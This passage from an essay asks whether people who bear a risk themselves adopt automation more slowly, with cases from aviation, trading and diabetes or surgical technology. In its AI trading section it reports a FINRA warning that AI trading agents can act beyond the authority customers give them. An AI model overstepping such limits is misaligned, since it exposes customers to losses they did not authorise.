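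Airlines could have justified the purchase out of self-interest, without a rule. They had 0.18 terrain crashes per million flight hours in 1999, according to NBAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems*. At that rate, an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year would have about a 1 in 1,850 chance of a terrain crash each year. If a crash cost the airline $100 million, its expected loss would be $54,000 a year, and a $92,500 system that prevented nine tenths of such crashes would pay for itself in about two years. For an American airline, the risk was probably lower and the payback slower. The first system detected only the ground directly below the aircraft. Most airlines chose not to buy it, though it may have been an even better investment because terrain crashes were more common in the early 1970s.

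The same NBAA page cites an Airbus study in which the rate later fell by 89%. It attributes the drop to the technology, how widely operators installed it, and how well crews used it, so the equipment alone doesn't account for all of it.

Operators of business aircraft objected to the 2000 mandate. Their association, NBAA, argued that flights with professional crews were already as safe as airline flights and that its members' safety culture mattered more than any single device. Many of those who objected would have been aboard the aircraft themselves. FAA (2000) recounts that the NTSB had recommended the requirement after a Learjet hit the ground near Dulles in 1994, killing 12 people.

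Collision avoidance is a less useful test because airlines had little chance to buy the system, TCAS, before it was required. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft and instructs a pilot to climb or descend. In 1986 an airliner and a small private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people, 15 of them on the ground. Congress then required TCAS on airliners, and the FAA issued its rule in January 1989, according to FAA (2001). Airlines had until then flown TCAS mainly in trials. A year after issuing the rule, the FAA relaxed the schedule for aircraft with more than 30 seats. FAA's *TCAS II Implementation Schedule* (1990) explains that the original schedule might have pulled maintenance staff away from other safety work.

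An airline that installs TCAS also protects people in the other aircraft and on the ground, but it gets nothing for doing so. The exposure share is therefore lower than for a terrain warning system, which mainly protects the aircraft that carries it.

### Why pilots distrusted machines built to save them

Airline pilots decided whether to obey the systems their employers bought, but not which systems to buy, so their opinions can't explain much of the delay in buying. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley identify false alarms as a common reason why people neglect automation, and early ground-proximity systems produced many. Suppose a system gives one false warning in 1,000 flights, and a crew is about to hit the ground on one flight in a million. Then there are 1,000 false warnings for each true one. A crew that learns to ignore the warnings is behaving quite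 reasonably, but could die by ignoring a true one.

More is at stake when a machine takes the controls. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts when a fighter is about to hit the ground, rolls it upright and pulls it up, then returns control to the pilot. Pilots who black out in a hard turn, or lose track of which way is up, have no other defence. Testing began in the 1980s, but the system didn't enter service on the F-16 until 2014. It has since saved more than ten pilots.

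Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and a sudden automatic pull-up could spoil an attack or throw them into another aircraft. So the developers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was to stay out of the pilot's way, and their third was to prevent collisions. Pilots could also switch the system off. It took three decades for several reasons, including money and the limits of early computers and terrain maps. But the developers were also trying to satisfy pilots who feared being killed by a system meant to protect them, and that fear came from their personal exposure to the risk. If pilots are equally suspicious of every new machine, they'll be slow to accept both dangerous automation and automation that would save their lives.

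### One pilot in the cruise

The European planemakers Airbus and Dassault now want to let one pilot fly an airliner during the cruise while the other sleeps. They proposed this to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Reuters' *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030* reports. Both pilots would still be at the controls for take-off and landing. Airlines carry extra pilots on long flights so that crews can rest, and the proposal would let them carry fewer at a time when pilots are scarce. The manufacturers argue that cockpits already have enough automation for one person to manage the cruise, with some new systems, procedures and training.

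Pilot unions answer that the second pilot checks the first one's work, shares the load when something breaks and takes over if the first collapses. The International Transport Workers' Federation joined their campaign in December 2026. In its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, Sara Nelson, who leads an American flight attendants' union, calls the idea "cost-cutting dressed up as progress". Crews would die in a crash, so their opposition fits the exposure argument. But pilots might also lose their jobs if airlines needed fewer of them, so we can't tell how much of the opposition comes from fear of crashing.

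EASA commissioned research into the question. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on surveys, interviews and two simulator experiments, and found several gaps that nobody had yet closed:

- In one simulation, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. The monitoring equipment the researchers identified was slower and less accurate, particularly when the pilot was only partly impaired.
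- A pilot who has just woken can be mentally impaired for up to 35 minutes. In the simulator, most crews struggled to keep to a fixed recovery period when something had gone wrong.
- A pilot alone has nobody to catch their errors.
- The solo period would last 120 to 150 minutes and the pilot couldn't leave the seat, while healthy pilots need the toilet every two hours or so.

EASA concluded that the research couldn't sufficiently show that, with current cockpits, reduced-crew operations would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. It will now focus on better technology for two-pilot crews and wants that technology proven there first. It had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*).

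The finding is that nobody has shown it to be safe, which is weaker than finding it dangerous. The manufacturers hadn't given the researchers details of some planned systems, and at least one experiment had few participants. Rutten and colleagues also doubt that airlines would save much unless the EU relaxed its limits on working hours, which makes the manufacturers' enthusiasm a little puzzling.

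The rules for private and business jets have sometimes been looser. In September 2026 the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that let a single pilot fly Cessna Citation 500-series jets, a change affecting about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*).

### After a crash

Airlines and crews kept flying the Boeing 737 MAX after learning of a fault in its automation. Its flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down repeatedly because of one bad sensor. In October 2018 it brought down a Lion Air flight, killing 189 people. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and many pilots learned that it existed only in the following weeks. Some were furious. In March 2019, with the aircraft still in service, the same fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing another 157 people.

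After the second crash, a few airlines stopped flying the MAX on their own initiative, and regulators grounded the rest within days. In the four and a half months between the crashes, Boeing had issued instructions for handling the fault but hadn't finished repairing it. Everyone who kept flying the aircraft during that time had the personal exposure that the strong form of the claim relies on. The manufacturer and the regulator had also told them the aircraft was safe, and pilots who refused to fly would have risked their pay.

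Passengers can avoid a type of aircraft more easily than its crew can, but they have been asked whether they would more often than they have done so. In May 1979 an engine tore off an American Airlines DC-10 during takeoff from Chicago, and the crash killed 273 people. The FAA grounded the type for five weeks. In *After the Crash* (1983), Arnold Barnett and Anthony LoFaso examined traffic after the DC-10 returned to service and found little sign that travellers were avoiding it. After another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, Barnett and other colleagues found a drop in bookings that soon faded.

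The MAX produced a similar gap between the risks people say they would take and the risks they do take. In a 2019 Barclays survey, 44% of fliers said they would wait at least a year after the MAX returned to service before flying on one. It returned at the end of 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted normal booking patterns, so the first year's bookings are hard to interpret. But the longer record shows no sign of a lasting boycott. Ryanair, which flies well over a hundred MAX jets, carried a record 184 million passengers in the year to March 2024.

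Many of those passengers may not have known they were boarding a MAX. Ryanair paints "737-8200" on its MAX aircraft instead of "MAX", and few people check the aircraft type before they buy a cheap ticket. We therefore can't tell from passenger numbers how many people knew and chose to fly anyway.

The risk of one flight was also small. Before the grounding, the MAX had two fatal crashes in very roughly 500,000 flights, or 1 in 250,000. Using Jones's figure of $250,000 for a year of life, a passenger with 40 years left should have been willing to pay about $40 to fly on a different model. That justifies a few minutes of rebooking, but not cancelling a holiday. After the repair the risk was presumably much smaller, and the people who told Barclays they would wait a year were probably more careful than they needed to be.

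### What certification hides

In all these cases, a regulator or military authority examined the equipment before anyone could rely on it in ordinary service. A new airliner system may therefore arrive slowly because airlines are cautious, or because it requires years of paperwork and testing that even a reckless airline couldn't skip. Where the FAA set a deadline, it mostly determined how fast airlines adopted the system. Airlines have never been allowed to use one pilot during cruise, so nobody knows how many would do so today if they could.

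Certification can also speed up adoption. An owner who bought a glass cockpit in 2004 knew that the FAA had approved it, and airlines ordered thousands of MAXs without having to understand their software. These buyers relied on regulators to be cautious for them, so they weren't necessarily careless about their own lives or their passengers'. Without a regulator, they might have checked the safety of the technology more carefully themselves, or they might have trusted the seller.

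Homebuilt aircraft come closest to an unregulated market, since American owners can fit them with uncertified screens and autopilots. But people who are happy to fly an aircraft they built themselves are an unusual group, so their choices are a poor guide to what others would do.

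## Does having one's own money at stake slow financial automation?

Financial exposure is easier to measure than a driver's fear of a crash because it is counted in dollars. Some of the best evidence on how it affects risk-taking concerns bankers and doesn't involve automation.

### Bankers with more or less to lose

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies banks in New England between 1867 and 1880, when new marriage laws reduced how much some bankers could lose. Traditionally, most of what a wife owned became her husband's when they married, so his creditors could take it. The new laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. A banker who married after the change therefore had less to lose than one who married before it, even if their banks were similar and their wives equally rich.

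Suppose a banker has $10,000, his wife brought another $10,000 to the marriage, and his bank's failure would leave him owing $20,000. He could lose both sums if they married before the law, but the household would keep her $10,000 if they married after it.

Banks whose managers had married after a law that reduced their liability borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and took longer to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest among the bankers whose liability fell most, which age alone wouldn't explain, though the men who married later may also have been younger and bolder. This is good evidence for the weak form of the claim, that people with more to lose take fewer risks.

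The 2008 financial crisis seems to suggest that having one's own money at stake does not slow financial automation. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) compared 95 American banks by how much their chief executives stood to gain or lose when the share price moved. The median chief executive held shares and options worth $35.6 million, about eight times a year's pay. James Cayne of Bear Stearns held over $1 billion worth.

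Banks whose leaders had the most at stake in dollars did worse in the crisis, the opposite of what we would expect if exposure had made these executives careful. An increase of one standard deviation in the dollar measure went with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008. When Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured the stake as a percentage of the bank instead, they found no significant relationship with share returns. Large stakes therefore don't seem to have helped, and they may have hurt.

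The executives evidently didn't expect the crash. More than three quarters reported selling no shares, and a search found no trades that would have protected them against a fall. They lost $31.5 million each on average, about half of what their shares had been worth, although the median loss was $5.1 million.

Both studies can be right because liability and share ownership affect a decision differently. In the threshold rule, personal liability increases the loss from failure without changing the gain, while owning more shares increases the gain and the loss in the same proportion. Suppose a bank can make an investment that earns $100 million a year, and its chief executive thinks it has a 1 in 100 chance each year of losing $5 billion. An executive who owns 1% of the bank expects to gain $1 million a year and lose $500,000. One who owns 2% expects to gain $2 million and lose $1 million.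 Both should go ahead, unless the possible loss is so large relative to their wealth that they'd rather not gamble.

If the true chance is 1 in 20, the investment loses money on average, and the executive with the bigger stake loses more. A larger stake gives someone a reason to investigate the risk, but they can still misjudge it.

The New England managers who made fraudulent loans, by contrast, knew what they were doing. Exposure is probably better at preventing risks that people know they're taking than risks they have misjudged, such as a hidden fault in a trading program.

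### Traders automated quickly

High-frequency trading, in which computers place and cancel orders within fractions of a second, grew from about 20% of US stock trading in 2005 to about 60% in 2009. In Europe it grew from almost nothing to around 40% in five years. Many of the firms doing it traded with their own capital, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014). When an algorithm made a bad trade, the firm that had chosen to run it immediately lost its own money, so the firm's exposure share for ordinary trading losses was close to 1. However, a program that disrupted the whole market could hurt many others.

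These firms limited their risk by holding small positions for short periods rather than by delaying automation. They tried to end each day with almost no open positions.

Waiting to automate was also risky, because a firm that earns its income by offering to buy and sell shares loses money when faster traders take advantage of its out-of-date prices. Once some competitors had automated, exposure to losses became a reason for other firms to automate quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, had also helped automation by moving share prices from fractions to decimals and making it easier to trade across competing exchanges.

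High-frequency trading later fell back to about half of US stock trades. Falling profits are a more likely reason than fear of accidents. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that average profits fell from about a tenth of a penny per share to a twentieth of a penny, and that the industry's US revenue fell from $7.2 billion in 2009 to $1.3 billion in 2014.

Automation kept spreading in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Haynes and Roberts (2019), in *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, measured the automated share of trading volume for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator:

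| Type of futures | November 2014 to October 2016 | November 2016 to October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Currencies | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| Share indexes | 71.6% | 73.7% |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% |
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% |
| Agriculture | 48.5% | 55.5% |

In the most popular futures on the S&P 500 share index, computers handled 77% of the volume in outright trades, which are simple bets on where the price will go. They handled only 32% in spread trades, where a trader buys one contract and sells a related one so that gains and losses partly cancel out. Traders had therefore automated outright trades more, even though a faulty program can usually lose money faster in them. Spread trades may simply be harder to automate, so this doesn't show that traders were reckless, but there is little sign that exposure slowed them down.

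### When many programs sell at once

In the 1980s, pension funds and other large investors adopted portfolio insurance, a strategy meant to let them stay in the stock market without losing more than a chosen amount. It used a formula to sell shares, or more often share index futures, as prices fell.

In one simple version, a fund worth $100 million sets a floor of $90 million and invests five times the difference, or $50 million, in shares. If shares fall by 10%, the fund is worth $95 million and holds $45 million in shares. Five times the new difference is only $25 million, so the fund has to sell $20 million of shares. If it can sell them before prices fall again, it will lose less in the next fall.

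The formula works only if someone else will buy at close to the current price. That is a reasonable assumption for one fund, but much less reasonable when many funds use similar formulas. The presidential commission that investigated the 1987 crash estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. If funds with $60 billion had all followed the simple rule, a 10% fall would have required them to sell $12 billion.

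In the week before the crash, share prices fell by roughly that much. The commission estimated that by Friday 16 October the formulas required at least $12 billion of sales, and that the funds had made less than $4 billion of them. Other traders could guess that more selling was coming, so they had a strong reason to sell first. On Monday the funds sold heavily into a market with too few buyers, futures prices dropped far below share prices, and the selling spread back to the stock exchange. The Dow Jones index, which tracks 30 large American companies, lost more than a fifth of its value that day.

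A fall that large between trades would have pushed the example fund below its floor. Many real funds, and the people who depended on them, also lost more than the strategy was supposed to allow. Investors who had never used portfolio insurance lost money too. There was no automatic market-wide trading halt, and no one could see how much selling the formulas were about to trigger.

Exposure had encouraged investors to adopt this automation, which they bought because they feared losing money. Many of them dropped it after the crash, as the strong form of the claim predicts, but by then the harm had happened. The lasting control came from exchanges and regulators, who introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988.

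The flash crash of 6 May 2010 also began with an investor protecting itself against a fall in prices. A mutual fund company hedged shares it already held by using a program to sell 75,000 share index futures worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a pace set to 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The Dow fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes and then rebounded. According to the Congressional Research Service, the official investigation concluded that high-frequency trading hadn't caused the crash but may have made it worse.

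Many firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved strangely. The pauses protected the firms' own money from trades based on bad information, but they made the crash worse for everyone still trading because they left the market with even fewer buyers. Some shares briefly sold for a penny.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, partly for customers and partly for itself. On 1 August 2012 a fault in its software cost it more than $460 million, nearly all of it the firm's own money. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out how it happened:

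1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left the code on the servers that sent its orders to the market.
2. In 2005 it moved the part of the code that told Power Peg to stop once it had filled an order. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new software reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked.
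4. From about 8 am on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg. They weren't designed as alerts, and no one acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
5. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, the old code started buying and selling without stopping. It turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades.
6. Staff tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code there too.

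After 45 minutes, Knight had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own. Its trades also moved prices, so some other investors got worse prices than they should have and some got better ones. In 37 stocks, prices moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving this system with the orders entering it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it didn't stop trading. The main screen for monitoring risk fell behind when trading was heavy, and it didn't show the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. Staff had no written instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system.

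Some of these protections would have cost almost nothing. If having a second technician check the servers cost $100, the check would have paid for itself by preventing one loss of this size in 4.6 million installations. Knight bore nearly all of the direct loss, so self-interest alone justified the check, but the firm hadn't thought of this failure.

Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to set real prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It responded by restricting that system and adding a check of the test data to a list, but it didn't examine whether its other systems could send out bad orders for other reasons. Losing its own money made Knight more careful, but only about the mistake it had just made.

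Knight's shareholders bore most of the loss from the accident. By the following Monday, the share price was 70% lower than on the day before the accident, according to the Times Colonist's *Knight given lifeline after stock glitch*. A group of investors put in $400 million to save the firm, in return for the right to 267 million new shares. The existing owners had about 98 million shares, so they would be left with around 27% of the company. The technician who missed the server and the managers who hadn't required a second check presumably lost much less. A firm's exposure may not make its staff careful if most of the loss falls on shareholders.

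### Did firms slow down or add controls?

Knight hardly stopped after the accident. Five days later, Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that the new money would let it return to normal operations at once. Two large brokerages had already started sending it orders again, according to Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue* (2012). Other customers were warier, at least for a while. Gandel (2012), in *Trading plummets at Knight Capital*, reports that volume on Knight Match, a trading system popular with high-frequency firms, fell by 44% between July and August.

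In the years that followed, the automated share of trading rose in every major group of futures, with no sign of a wider retreat from automation.

It's harder to tell how many of the new controls were voluntary. Before the accident, Knight had chosen to shut down some of one group's trading strategies automatically when their losses passed a limit, but it hadn't done the same for the whole firm. Exchanges later offered "kill switches" that cut off a trading firm if its orders exceeded a preset limit. The exchanges had a commercial reason to do this, but regulators were also pressing for better controls.

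A binding rule already required the controls that Knight lacked. The SEC adopted it after the flash crash, and it requires brokers to block erroneous orders, and orders that exceed a set limit on the firm's capital, before they reach the market. When Knight's staff reviewed the firm's systems against the rule, they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They concluded that the firm complied without considering what would happen if the system that sent out orders malfunctioned.

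So both exposure and regulation failed in Knight's case. The rule did specify the right precaution, and the settlement required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) also announced a $12 million penalty, but this was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it can't have given the firm much more reason to be careful.

In 2015 the CFTC tried to go further in futures by proposing to require the trading firm, its broker and the exchange each to check automated orders before they were executed. By then, more than 70% of futures trading was automated, according to *Statement of Chairman Timothy Massad Regarding Proposed Rule on Automated Trading*. *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) records that the CFTC dropped the plan after objections from the industry. It adopted broader principles for exchanges instead. Many firms and exchanges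 were already using similar controls by that time. Their own losses surely gave them some reason to, but so did existing rules and the prospect of stricter ones.

### Letting AI agents trade

Ordinary investors can now let AI agents trade for them. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched a service in June 2026 that lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade and make payments from a customer's account, within limits the customer sets. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) reports that the German broker Scalable Capital has since opened its platform to AI assistants too. It also reports a warning from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, that agents can act beyond their authority.

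After the broker Robinhood released AI trading tools, American lawmakers were questioning the SEC about the safety of such trading by July, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Two months later, Robinhood went ahead with a much larger launch. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that customers can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

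In October, Interactive Brokers began letting customers' AI systems watch the market, check opportunities against instructions written in ordinary language, and place orders without approval for each trade, according to Bulusu (2026), in *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface*. Charles Schwab was more careful. Its limited trial uses one AI model, which can't move clients' funds, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026). Schwab plans to add more clients and models within months.

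Exposure to losses doesn't easily explain the difference between the two brokers, because customers bear most trading losses at both. Both firms also operate under the same American rules. Interactive Brokers has many professional customers, who may want more freedom and be better able to judge the risk. Schwab may also want to protect a reputation for caution.

Customers' own caution is even harder to judge. Robinhood's "millions" are people who can use the agents, and there seem to be no public figures for how many do or how much the agents have lost. Even with a count of users, we would know little about how much they were risking. If an agent can't borrow or reach the rest of a customer's money, someone with $50,000 who gives it $1,000 to trade can lose only 2% of their savings. They are risking much less than someone who waits a year and then hands over everything, even though they adopted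 earlier.

A small account limits what one customer can lose, but it doesn't stop agents from making the same mistake together. If many customers rely on models from the same two companies, their agents could all react to bad news by trying to sell at once, as the pension funds did in 1987.

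## Do patients adopt medical automation more slowly than hospitals?

If personal exposure slows adoption, patients should adopt automation that risks their own lives more slowly than hospitals adopt machines that could hurt only their patients. Someone with diabetes who lets software control their insulin risks their life from the first night, whereas an investor can limit their risk by giving a trading agent only 2% of their savings.

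### How software can deliver a fatal dose

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body use blood sugar. Without injected insulin they die, but too much can lower their blood sugar enough to cause a seizure, a coma or death. Even with modern sensors and pumps, they make dozens of potentially life-and-death treatment decisions every day, according to *Transformations in Diabetes Care*.

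Automated insulin delivery takes over many of those decisions. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates how much insulin the person needs, and a pump delivers it. Loop, a free iPhone app that patients and their families developed, predicts future glucose levels from the insulin already delivered, the food the user has entered and the recent trend, and adjusts for errors in its earlier predictions. It then raises or lowers the pump's background flow of insulin. Engineers call this a hybrid system because the user still has to enter meals.

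Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the target is 110. Their true level is 120, but a faulty sensor reads 300. The algorithm calculates that they need 3.8 units, enough to lower their glucose by 190, which is more than the 120 they have. Insulin can't be removed from the body, so even if the algorithm detects the error, it can only stop the pump. The person then needs sugar quickly, and may be asleep. Loop usually adds insulin gradually, which leaves some time to notice the error. Too little insulin is also dangerous, because acids can build up in the blood and kill.

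### Patients who built their own

In 2013, people with diabetes and their families began working together online to build automated insulin delivery systems, under the hashtag #WeAreNotWaiting. At first they mainly wanted to see their own sensor data in real time, which the manufacturers didn't let them do. *From digital health to learning health systems* recounts how Dana Lewis, who has diabetes and had no medical or technical background, built a working system by experimenting on herself and then published the method. Her OpenAPS project and a similar one, Loop, both date from 2015. The FDA approved the first commercial system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in September 2016.

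Loop originally worked only with Medtronic pumps that accepted unsecured commands from other devices, so its users depended on a security weakness. According to *Evidence on User-Led Innovation in Diabetes Technology (The OPEN Project)*, users had to build their own systems and run them at their own risk. Open-source licences also usually deny liability. An adult who built a system therefore had an exposure share close to 1.

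Estimates of how many people did so vary widely. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* gives about 1,500 for the three main systems in 2019. Orders for a small radio device that Loop needed suggested up to 9,000 users by February 2020, though some buyers may have ordered spares or never finished building. OpenAPS counts only people who report themselves as users, so it treats its count as a minimum and puts the true number in the thousands. Another estimate is more than 10,000 worldwide. Even the highest estimate is well under 1% of the millions of people with type 1 diabetes.

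### What happened to the people who tried it

The first large study of Loop, *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021), followed Americans who had already decided to use it. They were just starting, received no guidance from the researchers and shared their data for six months. The 558 people in the analysis kept their glucose in the recommended range 67% of the time before Loop and 73% with it. The improvement appeared on the first day and was largest at night, when users were least likely to be checking.

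Users reported severe lows, episodes in which they were too impaired to treat themselves, at a rate of 181 per 100 people per year in the three months before the study. During the study the rate was 18.7. This tenfold drop probably overstates the improvement, because the earlier figure came from memory, while the researchers reviewed each later report and counted only those that met their definition. Some people may also have started using Loop after a few unusually bad months and would have improved anyway. But the researchers attributed only one of the 51 severe lows during the study to Loop, and it didn't involve a seizure or loss of consciousness.

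These users weren't typical patients. Their glucose control was good before they started, 70% of those who reported their income had at least $100,000 a year, and 86% had a degree or, if they were children, a parent with one.

The randomised CREATE trial, reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), addressed the lack of a control group. It assigned 44 people to an open-source system and 53 to a pump and sensor without the automation. Half of the participants were children. After 24 weeks, time in range had risen from 61% to 71% with the automation and fallen from 58% to 55% without it. The adjusted difference of 14 percentage points equals more than three hours a day. Nobody in either group had a severe low or a dangerous build-up of acid. Two people withdrew because their devices kept losing contact with each other.

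CREATE is strong evidence that the algorithm works, but it was too small to reveal much about rare disasters. Its 44 users contributed about 20 years of use between them, so a fault that killed 1 user in 1,000 each year would have had about a 2% chance of killing anyone during the trial. People learned much more from actual use. OpenAPS roughly estimates that the community has run these systems for over 100 million hours, or about 11,500 years. The same fault would probably have killed about a dozen people in that time, although their families and doctors might have blamed the diabetes.

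### One overdose and a warning

In May 2019 the FDA warned patients against using unauthorised diabetes devices after a report that one user had an insulin overdose and needed medical attention. The system had repeatedly acted on falsely high glucose readings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning* (2019). The patient survived, and it wasn't clear whether the sensor or the software was at fault.

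There is no sign that many users pulled back. The estimate of up to 9,000 Loop users dates from nine months after the warning, although nobody counted users the same way before and after it. The addition of the Omnipod that spring may have mattered more for Loop than the warning did, because this pump was much easier to get than the old Medtronic models. The community tested the connection for months before releasing it in April 2019. Lum and colleagues stopped enrolling people that August, and 90% of their participants used only the Omnipod, so most of them trusted their lives to a connection that had been public for a few months at most.

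The FDA later cleared more automated systems, including Tandem's Control-IQ in December 2019 and, after that, Tidepool Loop, a version of the patients' own app. Tidepool had planned to support its application with data that Lum and colleagues collected from people who used the app without FDA approval. According to *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* (Boughton and Hovorka, 2024), automated delivery had become the standard of care for type 1 diabetes by 2024. *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes* (Hejla, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) found that young people in British Columbia did about as well with open-source systems as with a commercial one.

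### Why people stopped using the 670G

Many patients who got the first approved system, Medtronic's 670G, soon switched its automation off, but this may not reflect the caution that the exposure argument predicts. The automation, called Auto Mode, adjusted the background flow of insulin every five minutes. It also required users to enter their meals and to prick a finger every 12 hours to calibrate the sensor, and again whenever the pump prompted them.

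*One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) followed 79 children and adults. After a year, 26 of them had stopped using Auto Mode. Sixteen blamed sensor problems, three had trouble getting supplies, and three, about 4% of those who had started, were afraid of low glucose. The other four preferred injections or found that the system interfered with sports.

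*Real world hybrid closed‐loop discontinuation* (2020) found a similar pattern among 92 young users. They used Auto Mode 65.5% of the time in the first month and 51.2% after six months, by which point 28 had stopped using it. Those who quit complained most about calibrations, alarms and the time the system took. Users with the highest average glucose before they started, who had the most to gain, were the most likely to quit.

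Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2019) reports that 21 of the 28 young people who quit also stopped wearing the glucose sensor. Someone afraid that the algorithm would give them too much insulin would have good reason to turn it off but keep the sensor, which could warn them of low blood sugar. People who stop using both are more likely to be tired of the whole system.

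Some of the 16 people who blamed the sensor may also have been worried, since repeated wrong readings are annoying but could also make the pump deliver the wrong dose. These studies also leave out anyone too frightened to get the device. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* reports that 31% of one group of adults never switched the automatic feature on, and it lists fears among several reasons people give for stopping.

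But making the product easier to use seems to have helped. *Closed-loop systems* credits Medtronic's next model, the 780G, with improving many of the things that had driven people away. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* suggests that fewer people may be giving up on later systems, although an insulin overdose would be just as deadly with them.

### Surgical robots spread ahead of the evidence

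Hospitals decide whether to buy surgical robots, but patients bear most of the physical harm if an operation goes badly. A surgeon controls the robot's instruments from a console and makes almost all the decisions. Hospitals' use of these robots therefore shows how readily they adopt unproven equipment, but not how much control they would give to software.

Sheetz, Claflin and Dimick (2020), in *Trends in the Adoption of Robotic Surgery for Common Surgical Procedures*, used surgeons' own reports of 169,404 operations at 73 Michigan hospitals to measure the share that used a robot:

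| Operation | 2012 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All general surgery | 1.8% | 15.1% |
| Groin hernia repair | 0.7% | 28.8% |
| Abdominal wall hernia repair | 0.5% | 22.4% |
| Bowel removal | 2.5% | 16.3% |
| Gallbladder removal | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| Complex cancer operations | 2.1% | 3.9% |

This growth is notable because Sheetz and colleagues found little good evidence that robotic surgery benefits patients. Observational studies had not shown better results than established methods for groin hernia repair, bowel removal or gallbladder removal. Randomised trials had found no benefit in rectal cancer and possibly worse outcomes in cervical cancer. Robotic surgery could also cost up to 25% more than ordinary keyhole surgery, which it was partly replacing. The FDA warned against using robots for breast and cervical cancer, but surgeons could largely use them for whatever they thought appropriate.

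Competition between hospitals may explain the growth of robotic surgery better than its medical benefits do. Sheetz and colleagues cite research in which patients in highly competitive markets were two to five times as likely to get robotic surgery, and hospitals began advertising their robots as soon as they bought them. A hospital that waited for better evidence could lose patients to competitors that already had robots.

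*Assessment of Out-of-Pocket Costs for Robotic Cancer Surgery in US Adults* describes patient demand as a key reason why hospitals pay for robots, and advertising increases that demand. Some patients had therefore asked for the robot, which makes robotic surgery a less clear example of one party choosing and another bearing the harm. These patients wanted the robot even though they were fully exposed to any harm, presumably because they thought newer meant better.

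Surgical robots spread faster for some operations than for others. Marcus, Hughes‐Hallett and colleagues (2017) found that hospitals in England took them up fairly fast for prostate removal but slowly for hysterectomy between 2006 and 2014. In Japan, surgeons used robots in 91.9% of radical prostate removals by the 2023 financial year, a far higher share than in other operations, according to *Unveiling the Chasm in Japanese robot-assisted surgery diffusion*. The patient bears the physical risk in all of these operations, so exposure can't explain why robots were adopted so much sooner for some than for others. In Michigan, robot use barely changed for complex cancer operations. Surgeons may have been careful where a mistake would be most serious, or the robots may have been less useful there.

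### AI arrives in hospitals

Hospitals have adopted generative AI, which produces text and other content, much faster than they adopted robots. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of American hospitals had generative AI built into their patient records systems in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to within a year. A survey between April and October 2025 put the figure at 61%, slightly above the 56.2% expected from those plans. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that, with tools outside the records system included, 77% used generative AI and 81% used AI of some kind. Electronic records had spread more slowly, despite large federal subsidies.

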